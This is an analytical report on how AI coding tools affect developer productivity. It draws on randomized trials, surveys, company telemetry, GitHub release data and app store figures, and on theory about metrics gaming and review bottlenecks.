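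In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The estimate rises from a 6% speed-up across the whole trial to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large gain. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. These figures come only from tasks that developers were willing to submit. If the tasks they held back were of a different kind, like the 20-hour jobs above, no adjustment of the submitted ones would recover the gain.

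### Losing the comparison with no AI

A better version of the same trial would be expensive. At $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI costs $300, while the same task costs $3,000 if it takes 20 hours without AI, and the difference grows as the tools improve. METR considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to accept random assignment to work with or without AI.

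METR also considered assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. This would prevent developers from holding back individual awkward tasks. But even more people would refuse to join, because half the participants would have to give up AI completely. Lasting differences between developers would also add noise, so the trial would need many more developers.

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of refusal, since nobody has to give up AI tools. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, includes Amy Deng's attempt to estimate productivity gains from 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff using Claude Code. She treats the result as an upper bound. A transcript shows what the agent did, but someone still has to estimate how long a person would have needed without it, and whether they would have done the task at all.

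### Faster work and more valuable work

METR also returned to self-reports, this time with more careful questions, and surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. On three other questions, about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

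The value questions are different ways to estimate the same quantity. One is how many months a person would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another is how many copies of that person, all working without AI, the team would have to hire as replacements.

Speed and value can differ because people take on different tasks when AI makes some of them faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, and she wouldn't have done it because the dashboard isn't very important to the project. Counting all the hours it would have taken by hand as savings exaggerates what she gained.

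METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes between gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. An invented example shows how much these gains can differ. An analyst at a ferry company works 40 hours a week. Each analysis of passenger numbers is worth 10 points to the company, and each dashboard 6.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per analysis | 5 hours | 4 hours |
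| Time per dashboard | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| What she makes in a week | 8 analyses | 8 analyses and 4 dashboards |
| Value | 80 points | 104 points |

The eight analyses used to take her 40 hours and now take 32, so she does them 1.25 times as fast. Everything she now makes in a week would have taken 120 hours without AI (40 for the analyses and 80 for the dashboards), so by that measure she is three times as fast. But the value of her work has risen by only 30%. If a survey asked how much more productive AI has made her, she could truthfully give any of these three numbers.

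Value can rise more than speed if AI lets the analyst do something important that she couldn't do before. A question about hours would then understate the benefit. METR expects speed to rise more than value in most cases, and regards value as closer to what matters for AI research. It recommends that AI companies replace the speed questions used in earlier surveys, such as Anthropic's, with questions about value. It also suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people who do the work.

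Better questions don't stop people from misjudging their own gains, however. METR expected the answers to two of its value questions to match, but they differed noticeably. Its own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

The most extreme answers came from seven people, who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the increase in value.

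Looking back, the survey's median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. Both results can be true because the groups were different and the survey respondents were estimating value, not speed. But they had little way to check that estimate, their estimate of 2 times for March 2026, or the 2.5 times they expected a year later.

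Developers in the first trial believed that they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed, when the real figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of roughly 1.5. Dividing the threefold gain in speed reported here by 1.5 would leave a gain of about two, but only if the error were the same for this group and had not changed since the first trial, and there is no good reason to think either is true. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

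Respondents did seem to value the tools. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and some people named more than their whole estimated wage. Employees also might not pay much for a tool that mostly benefits their employer.

### Comparing one AI model with another

By the end of 2026, METR had tried a design in which nobody had to work without AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant the same task and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The participants had to make a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on new data, run faster. Each had eight hours to work, not counting time when only the AI was working.

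The pilot tested a way of measuring researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the effective output of a researcher's labour. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

The design fixes several problems with the late-2025 trial. Participants can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most, because there is only one task. They also have less reason to refuse to take part, since both groups get a capable model. Both groups' work is scored by the script's running time, so a group can't look faster by doing a worse job, at least if quality is judged by the script's speed.

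But a single fixed task can happen to suit a model unusually well, as the small web server probably suited Copilot. METR had tried to avoid this weakness in 2025 by letting developers bring their own work. Shortening a running time is convenient for an experiment because anyone can check the result with a clock, but many research tasks have no such score.

The speed-up also doesn't measure how much better the final result was. Suppose participants with the older model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in their eight hours. Those with the newer model get to 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, but by then they have used up the easy improvements, and they end the eight hours at 18. They reached 20 minutes 3.6 hours sooner, but their final script takes only 10% less time to run. How much of an improvement the newer model is depends on what a laboratory does with the saved hours.

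Most importantly, a comparison between two models can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Fable 5's speedup over no AI would be 1.8 times that of Opus 4.6, which the pilot didn't measure. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed the open-source developers, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.5 times as fast.

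METR could in principle estimate each new model's total gain over no AI by starting with one old comparison between a model and no AI, then comparing each new model to the one before. Every comparison would need similar people and the same task, and an error in one would carry over into all the later totals. The task would also have to be hard enough for the newest model but still manageable for someone without AI. Repeated comparisons like the pilot could be very useful for tracking whether each model helps more than the last, even without this chain.

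Even a reliable figure for researcher uplift wouldn't show how fast AI is progressing. METR used different evidence to examine that in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

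## A company that ordered its developers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the engineers met the target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to estimate how much of the increase came from AI and what else changed.

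The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of the analysis uses the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to telemetry from the AI tools Cursor and Claude Code, 451 of them started using at least one and 113 used neither.

### How much of the increase came from AI

Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's target counted merged pull requests and included engineers who produced nothing that month. By that count, output rose more, to 2.31 times its earlier level. New staff don't explain the increase, because the 246 developers who were active throughout raised their output 2.3-fold.

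Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among coworkers over the same months. This isolates the effect of AI if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Output was flat in the months before developers adopted AI, which supports that assumption. But the comparison can't rule out that some developers also changed how they worked in the month they started using AI.

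The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as someone started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. That alone would have taken the average from 21 pull requests a month to 31. The rest of the increase, to 44, coincided with changes that affected everyone, such as the mandate or the release of better models.

The researchers also estimated the average gain since adoption in several ways, and the results differ a good deal.

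| Comparison | Average gain after adoption |
| --- | --- |
| Developer's own earlier output, with one adjustment for the mandate | 42% |
| The same, with an adjustment for every calendar month | 22% |
| Only colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, first method | 18%, not significant |
| Only colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, second method | 14%, borderline |

He and his colleagues think the last two are too low, because those methods attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the date rather than to AI. The comparison group probably got some of the benefit too, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. We can be fairly confident that AI raised the count, but much less confident about the size of the increase.

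The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers on mature projects, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology. Managers gained most, at 86%, apparently because AI let people who had shipped little code contribute again.

The researchers couldn't separate the effect of practice with the tools from the effect of improvements in the models. When they tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, the estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

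### Doubling the count without doing more work

A developer can meet a target like this without producing anything extra. Suppose the ferry company's pet option takes 90 lines of code. The developer can submit it as one pull request, or split it into three of 30 lines each for the database, the booking page and the confirmation email, which triples the number of pull requests without changing what passengers get.

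A developer can double the number of changes she merges by splitting half of them into three each. If she usually merges 20 a month, she would then merge 10 whole changes and 30 smaller ones, for a total of 40.

| Per month | Before | After splitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 20 | 40 |
| Lines changed | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| New passenger features | 2 | 2 |
| Pull requests that someone later undoes | 1 | 1 |
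| Share undone | 5% | 2.5% |

If the fault sits in a single pull request, as in the last row, splitting also makes quality look twice as good. Splitting is hard to object to because small changes are easier to review and DORA recommends them.

Something similar happened at Uber after it introduced a dashboard of engineering statistics. Gergely Orosz and Kent Beck report in *Measuring developer productivity?* that the amount of code hardly changed but engineers created far more diffs, which drove up the cost of automated checks. Some managers set monthly targets for the number of diffs, and their engineers met the targets easily by making each diff smaller.

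He and colleagues looked for the same behaviour and didn't find it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Output rose only about 10% around the date of the mandate, when any effect of pressure alone should have appeared. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1.

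At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened an estimated 2.1 times as many pull requests for features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times overall, so the extra work doesn't seem to have been mostly housekeeping. The categories come from pull request titles and similar labels, though, and a third of the pull requests fit no category.

This is good evidence against crude gaming, but it doesn't show that the work was worth twice as much, since larger pull requests could just contain wordier code. He and his colleagues had no release records or issue tracker (the list of reported bugs and requests), so they couldn't check what the additional code achieved.

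### Who reviewed all that code

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
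| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handles 310. The number that get no written comment from a human reviewer has risen from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

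Review also became slower for pull requests that still received written human comments. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner, but only because more changes were merged without such comments.

The company's target metric reflected none of this. Some of it may help, because AI reviewers could catch faults that a tired colleague would miss, but researchers have only begun to test how well they do.

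### What a steady revert rate rules out

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests by the end of the study, and the share did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. This makes a sudden, large increase in badly broken code unlikely, because developers would have quickly noticed and reverted it.

Several less dramatic problems could leave the revert rate unchanged.

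| Possible problem | Why reverts might not rise | Other evidence at this company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller changes | Each piece has less in it that can go wrong | Pull requests grew larger |
| Less useful changes | Nobody bothers to undo harmless code | None |
| Lighter review | Faults that nobody notices stay in place | Human comments became rarer |
| Patches in place of reverts | AI makes a quick fix easier than undoing the change | Bug fixes rose faster than other work |

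The researchers also found that developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same margin. So these developers seem to have been busier overall, rather than spending a larger share of their work on repairs. The researchers call this only suggestive, because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

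As with DORA's failure rates, the share of pull requests that are reverted can stay the same while the number of reverts grows. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, an unchanged share would mean 3.1 times as many reverts. The share also misses problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody can safely change two years later.

### Why a target draws effort from everything else

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. Most jobs have several parts, and an employer can measure some of them much better than others. If the employer pays for the parts it can measure, workers give up pay when they spend time on the rest, so they shift their effort to the measured parts.

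In their first example, a school pays teachers for test scores, and the teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or writing. Critics of such schemes argue that a fixed salary would be better, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show when those critics are right.

Suppose a developer divides her week between coding, which the company counts, and everything it doesn't count, such as careful reviews and helping colleagues. Both are essential, so let the value of her week be the hours of one multiplied by the hours of the other. On a fixed salary she is content to work 40 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them. Her manager asks for 20 of each:

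value = 20 × 20 = 400

Now the company pays a bonus for each merged pull request. Coding earns her extra money and reviewing earns nothing, so she moves all her time to coding and even works five hours more:

value = 45 × 0 = 0

The developer works harder, the count more than doubles, and the company gets nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best simple contract in such a case is a fixed wage with no bonus, however accurately the company can count the measured part of the work.

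Real developers wouldn't stop reviewing altogether, because they take some pride in their work and their colleagues would complain. The theory also allows for bonuses when quality is inspected closely, as it often is in factories that pay by the piece, because inspection stops workers from neglecting it. A bonus for measured work can even improve unmeasured work if each makes the other easier, as when a developer who has just written a feature can quickly write good tests for it.

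The review figures at the company with the doubling target look much like what this theory predicts. But reviewers with twice the load and no extra time might approve more changes without comment even without a target, so the figures can't establish that incentives were the cause.

### McKinsey against Beck and Orosz

Two years before that mandate, people publicly disputed whether companies should measure developers at all. McKinsey's *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* argues that they should, based on a reasonable complaint that managers know less about software development than about sales or customer service, even though developers are expensive and most large companies now depend on software. Managers will make decisions about staff and tools anyway, and without data they have to rely on impressions.

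The consulting firm proposed to keep the DORA and SPACE metrics and add four of its own:

- the share of time developers spend on coding, building and testing, as opposed to integrating and releasing software
- a survey that compares a company's tools and working practices with those of its peers
- an analysis of what each person contributes to the team's list of planned work
- a score for the skills of the workforce

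McKinsey reported that nearly 20 companies had used the approach, and that their customers reported 20% to 30% fewer defects and customer satisfaction rose by 60 points. One company found that its developers were losing time to chores such as managing test data, so it automated those chores. McKinsey also warned that developers might game a count of commits by submitting smaller changes, and that deployment frequency is not a suitable measure of an individual's performance.

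Those results would be more convincing with a comparison group, since companies that hire consultants usually change several things at once. The time target is ambitious. McKinsey says top companies aim for developers to spend up to 70% of their time coding, building and testing, while Houck and colleagues put the average for coding, testing and debugging at 25% to 30%.

Beck, a software engineer who spent seven years at Facebook, and Orosz, who had managed engineers for five years, replied by describing a chain of four stages. The ferry company's pet option is an example.

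| Stage | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort | Planning and doing the work | 30 hours of design and coding |
| Output | What the team produces | The new option on the booking page |
| Outcome | What customers do differently | Fewer passengers phone to ask about dogs |
| Impact | What the company gains | More bookings and lower phone costs |

Measures at the start of the chain are easy to collect and game. Measures at the end are closer to what the company wants, but it is hard to tell who contributed what. Beck and Orosz object that nearly all of McKinsey's additions measure effort or output, which customers and investors don't care about.

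Their best evidence is Beck's account of surveys at Facebook. For about a year, the surveys gave useful feedback on how developers felt. Then someone turned the answers into a score, the score began to appear in performance reviews, and the company averaged the scores for each manager and director. Directors pressed managers for better numbers, and managers offered developers good reviews in return for top marks, so the company ended up knowing less than when it started.

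Beck and Orosz take the executives' complaint seriously. They describe a meeting in which sales leaders explained exactly how far they had missed their targets and why, while engineers said they had shipped one feature and were a little behind on replacing some old code. They also think outcomes can be gamed. In the second part of their reply, they recall a salesperson who held back finished deals until they were needed for a quarterly quota, and a recruiter who got every candidate to sign by promising some of them ten times the bonus they later received.

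Their own proposal has a similar weakness. They suggest that each team deliver at least one thing that customers can see every week, which a team could do by splitting a feature into weekly parts. They also count all DORA metrics as outcomes or impact, though a deployment changes what customers do only if they use what it contains.

The two sides agree more about measuring teams than about measuring individuals. Both would look for delays in a team's work, but Beck thinks nobody can sensibly say how much more productive one developer is than another. The experience of the company with the doubling target partly supports each side. Its developers didn't respond by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as Beck and Orosz might have expected. But managers couldn't tell from the target how strained review was or what customers gained.

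### Ranking people by their use of AI

Token spending measures how much of a resource developers consume, so it comes even earlier in the chain than output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. A manager who used token spending as a proxy for productivity would have reported a twentyfold gain. Token cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, from under $2 to about $19.

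Several large companies nevertheless encouraged such comparisons, or let employees make them. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which Roytburg says ranked the roughly 85,000 staff by tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that some employees left AI agents running for hours to use more tokens. Total usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, which would cost about $1.4 million at the $5 per million that Fortune cites. The employee took the leaderboard down after press reports, and Meta said it hadn't asked for this. But the company had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and it offered its best performers bonuses of 200% or more.

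Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has made the best case for heavy token use. He said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive as a result. A gain that large would justify the expense, but the figure is a manager's estimate for one exceptional engineer, who might have been the best without the tokens. The analyst Gil Luria, who criticised Amazon's leaderboard, concedes that most people won't try a new way of working without a reason.

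Other companies had problems with costs. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, cites an Axios report that another company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits for its staff. She also quotes Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, on "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to clean up. A token count would include the sender's usage but not the time colleagues spend cleaning up.

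Amazon had already scrapped its leaderboard when it published new guidance in October. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) put results ahead of the choice of tools. Osmonbekov reports that engineers who find AI unhelpful should document why and tell their manager, and that Amazon regards this as "a finding, not a failing".

Amazon still measures AI use, though. According to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026), the company wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In a memo, it calls token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" but adds that they have correlated well with the results that matter. Even if that is true, they may not be good targets. He and colleagues also found that heavy users merged more pull requests, but they caution that productive developers may simply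 use AI more. The correlation also weakens once people run agents on pointless tasks to raise their token count.

### Safeguards

The most practical protection is to pair the target with a measure of what it might damage. He and colleagues recommend that companies set goals for the coverage and depth of review alongside output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. In their own data, the harm from the doubling showed up in the review measures. In its memo, Amazon similarly asks managers to check whether their heaviest AI users also deliver more. The second measure can become a target too, since a company that rewards written review comments will soon get many that only say "looks good".

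Reporting results for teams instead of individuals also has some support. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that rewards for individual projects draw people away from shared work, where nobody can tell who contributed what. A developer who spends a morning on a colleague's difficult change lowers her own count but may raise the team's. Beck and Orosz recommend analysing data only at the level where people collect it, a rule that would have prevented much of the trouble at Facebook. Under that rule, a team can study its own numbers, but its director shouldn't average them to produce a ranking.

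The case for keeping metrics out of individual appraisal is stronger, because the theory and Beck's experience agree. Beck thinks a company that attaches money or status to a measure will never get accurate data from it again. Before offering any reward, he would ask what a clever, motivated employee could do to improve the number, and how much damage that could cause. This advice rests on a model and recollections, not on trials comparing companies with and without such rewards.

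Employees also have to believe that a metric won't affect their reviews, and several at Amazon doubted this. The company's October memo probably won't reassure them. Tilo notes that the memo describes the metrics as appropriate for engineers to use when thinking about their careers, but doesn't say whether they count in formal reviews or promotions.

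## More code, few more releases

The study of the doubling target had no release records, so it couldn't measure how much of the extra code reached customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) could track releases because it used public projects on GitHub. A release is a numbered version of a project that its owners publish for users. The paper estimates that AI tools raised developers' commits by up to 180% but their releases by only 30%.

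The study covers more than 100,000 developers and combines GitHub's public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot and when. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, as offered by Copilot in 2022; interactive agents such as Claude Code, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request. The agent users started using these tools in 2025, and the data on their work runs to March 2026.

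### Finding a fair comparison

These tools were not assigned at random, and developers often try a new tool when they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools and was active on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier. From these candidates, they chose the one with the most similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks.

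They then compared how much each person's output changed. If an adopter went from four commits a week to ten and her partner went from five to six, the estimated effect would be 150% minus 20%, or 130%.

The partners come from a year earlier because a developer who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. But anything else that made 2025 busier than 2024 can then look like an effect of the tool.

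As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopters of both had a burst of activity that mostly faded within about five weeks, so the main estimates use weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. Even in those weeks, Docker's adopters made 23% more commits than their partners. If that whole difference were bias, the effect of interactive agents on commits would fall from 109% to 86%, which is still large.

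### The gain at each stage

The table gives the estimated increases, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed | 228% (194 to 263) | 741% (704 to 779) | 658% (512 to 805) | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% (42 to 60) | 187% (179 to 195) | 52% (45 to 60) | 290% |
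| Commits | 36% (30 to 42) | 109% (104 to 114) | 34% (29 to 38) | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% (6 to 16) | 65% (61 to 70) | 72% (61 to 83) | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% (10 to 17) | 26% (24 to 27) | 14% (13 to 15) | 53% |
| Releases | 10% (2 to 18) | 20% (15 to 25) | Not measured | 30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates, so no one observed a group of developers raising its commits by 180%. If the people who adopted agents in 2025 already used autocomplete, multiplying the gains would make more sense. Commits would then rise by 230% and releases by 33%, which would widen the gap.

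The change in releases also varied widely by tool. Releases rose 29% among people who took up Claude Code and 38% among those who took up GitHub's autonomous agent, but hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. This may be because the tools have different effects or because they attract different people.

These are averages of individual percentages, which give an occasional programmer as much weight as a full-time one. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to three, and another from 50 to 60. Their average gain is 110%, but their combined commits rise by only 24%. The pattern on GitHub was similar, with interactive agents raising commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. The top 10% by commits gained 12%, and the top 10% by releases had no measurable gain. The total amount of software therefore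 probably grew by far less than the headline figures.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates a much smaller gain, even in activity. It used a classifier trained to spot AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this has raised code contributions by 3.6%, with nearly all of the gain going to experienced programmers. This study measures how much AI code a whole population produces, while the other measures what happens when someone takes up a tool. Still, the gap between 3.6% and 180% is a good reason not to treat either figure as the effect of AI on coding.

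### What the release count leaves out

For each week, Demirer and colleagues take the projects a developer has worked on in the past 12 weeks and count how many published at least one release that week. A project that publishes five releases in a week counts once, and a release counts even if a colleague did most of the work.

A developer can therefore raise her release count just by working on more projects. If she goes from four projects to five, and each publishes a release every month, her count rises by 25% even though no project ships any faster. With interactive agents, the number of projects per developer rose by 26% and releases by 20%, so the added projects could explain the whole increase in releases.

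The release estimate also covers far fewer people, only about 12% of the agent users in the commit analysis. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers had to drop everyone whose projects had published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. The estimate therefore leaves out someone who had never finished a project until she published one with Claude Code, although agents may help most in such cases.

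The comparison with Docker is less reassuring for releases than for commits. Docker's adopters published 12% more releases than their partners, compared with 10% more for autocomplete and 20% more for interactive agents. Docker may really help people publish software, so subtracting its whole effect would be too harsh. But if we did, the remaining eight points for interactive agents would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero.

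### More apps for the same audience

App stores are a useful check because they include first-time publishers and show whether anyone uses the software. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four of them.

| Store | New apps or extensions per month, before | By spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000, after years of decline | About 60,000 |
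| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023 | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge | A few hundred | No acceleration |

The researchers then totaled the use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play and ratings on the App Store, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. Total use stayed roughly flat in both stores and kept declining on Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

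Some of the extra apps could well have suited users better than their old ones. Demirer and colleagues rule this out because such apps would have found at least a small audience, but that conclusion seems too strong. If 21% of 40,000 apps a month reach ten ratings, that is 8,400 apps, while 14% of 100,000 is 14,000. The number of apps with some audience may therefore have risen by about two thirds, even though the total number of ratings stayed the same.

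The researchers also accept that flat usage doesn't necessarily mean the apps are bad. People have limited time for their phones, and only one app can rank first in a search, however many developers compete.

### Inside companies

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports a similar gap in its customers' telemetry. Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. Their code reviews took longer, and Faros found no measurable gain at the company level.

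Together, the first two figures imply about 64% more pull requests per completed task. Developers may have split their work into smaller pieces, taken on larger tasks or needed more corrections. Faros didn't assign AI at random, so something other than AI may explain why some teams were busier. Faros also sells tools for measuring whether AI spending pays off, so it benefits from reports that leave managers unsure.

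*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has stronger evidence. It uses records from 718 customers of Jellyfish, another measurement vendor, to compare companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. The comparison is more believable because approval and security checks delay adoption much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast their output is growing. The timing still isn't random, though.

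After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton also measured finished issues, the tasks that a company lists in a tracker such as Jira and closes once the code is live. These rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and the data rule out one of more than 12%. Completed projects showed the same pattern. Larger issues might have hidden a gain, so they trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

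These estimates come from the August version of the paper, which uses data to March 2026. Woodruff (2026) writes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that a November update extends the data to August.

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

A simple formula shows how much the other steps limit the gain from faster coding. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and suppose AI speeds up a share p of it by a factor s. The part without AI still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by:

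gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with several processors. Suppose a new feature on the ferry company's website takes ten hours of work, three of them coding. If AI makes coding three times as fast, p is 0.3 and s is 3, so the gain is 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25 times. If coding took no time at all, the gain would be 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 times. If AI sped up 90% of the work, the limit would be ten times. Once coding is fast, the company therefore gains more from using AI on other steps than from speeding up coding again.

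The formula makes Chen and Stratton's result less surprising. If coding is 30% of the work and became 1.3 times as fast, companies should finish only about 7% more work. Their data can't rule out a gain of that size, so there may have been one even though they found no significant rise.

The formula assumes that the other steps take the same time as before. Suppose three of the seven remaining hours are review.

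| Hours per feature | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | |
| Coding three times as fast | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| Review also twice as fast | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.54 times |
| Review takes half as long again | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 9.5 | 1.05 times |

The gain can exceed the supposed limit of 1.43 if AI helps with review too, but most of the gain disappears if AI-written code is harder to review.

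It also assumes that people can move to whichever step needs them. If only two senior engineers may approve changes and both are already fully booked, the company finishes no more features than before, and more changes wait for approval.

The mix of work must also stay the same. A developer who finishes four features in a 40-hour week saves eight hours when coding becomes three times as fast. She could spend those hours on small internal tools that require only coding and would have taken 24 hours by hand. Her week's work would then have taken 64 hours at the old speed, 1.6 times as long as before. As in METR's dashboard example, the value of her work has probably risen by less than that.

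Demirer and colleagues use a more general model that depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are like cars and wheels, where extra wheels are useless without extra cars. Above one, more code could largely make up for a lack of review. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to zero.

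With the researchers' fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, roughly the increase they found for autocomplete. Agents raised releases more, presumably because they also help with commits and pull requests. These numbers are rough because the researchers fitted two values to five estimates, assumed that every stage works alike, and held human effort at the later stages fixed. In practice, developers can use time saved on coding for reviews, so the model probably overstates the bottleneck.

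### Why activity outruns delivery

Several things could cause the gap, and a company would notice different signs of each.

| Explanation | What a company should see |
| --- | --- |
| Slow review | Finished changes pile up in front of reviewers |
| Low-value code | Changes go live, but they matter to few people |
| Delay | Releases catch up some months after the code |
| Better or internal software | Fewer faults, or useful programs that no count includes |

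There is good evidence of **slow review** inside companies. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on their study, reports a 49% increase in review time. The company with the doubling target also had slow reviews.

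On GitHub, however, most of the gain disappears before review, which normally starts when a developer opens a pull request. Lines of code rose to 17 times their earlier level, but commits rose to only 2.8 times theirs. Review could explain part of the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues can't confirm this, because they count pull requests when developers open them and don't track how many get stuck. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary for MIT Sloan, Eastwood calls human bottlenecks "the culprit". Demirer and colleagues also blame bottlenecks, but they infer them from how the gains shrink from stage to stage and don't measure how long changes wait for review.

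**Low-value code** is a better explanation for the early drop. Agents tend to write wordy code, so line counts exaggerate what they add. Line counts are a poor measure anyway, since Docker's adopters changed 183% more lines without any help from AI. Commit counts are more reliable, because the average commit didn't shrink after adoption, as it would have if developers had merely split the same work into more commits. But a commit of normal size can still be worthless, and nobody in these studies judged what the code was for. The growing share of apps without an audience suggests that at least some of it wasn't worth much.

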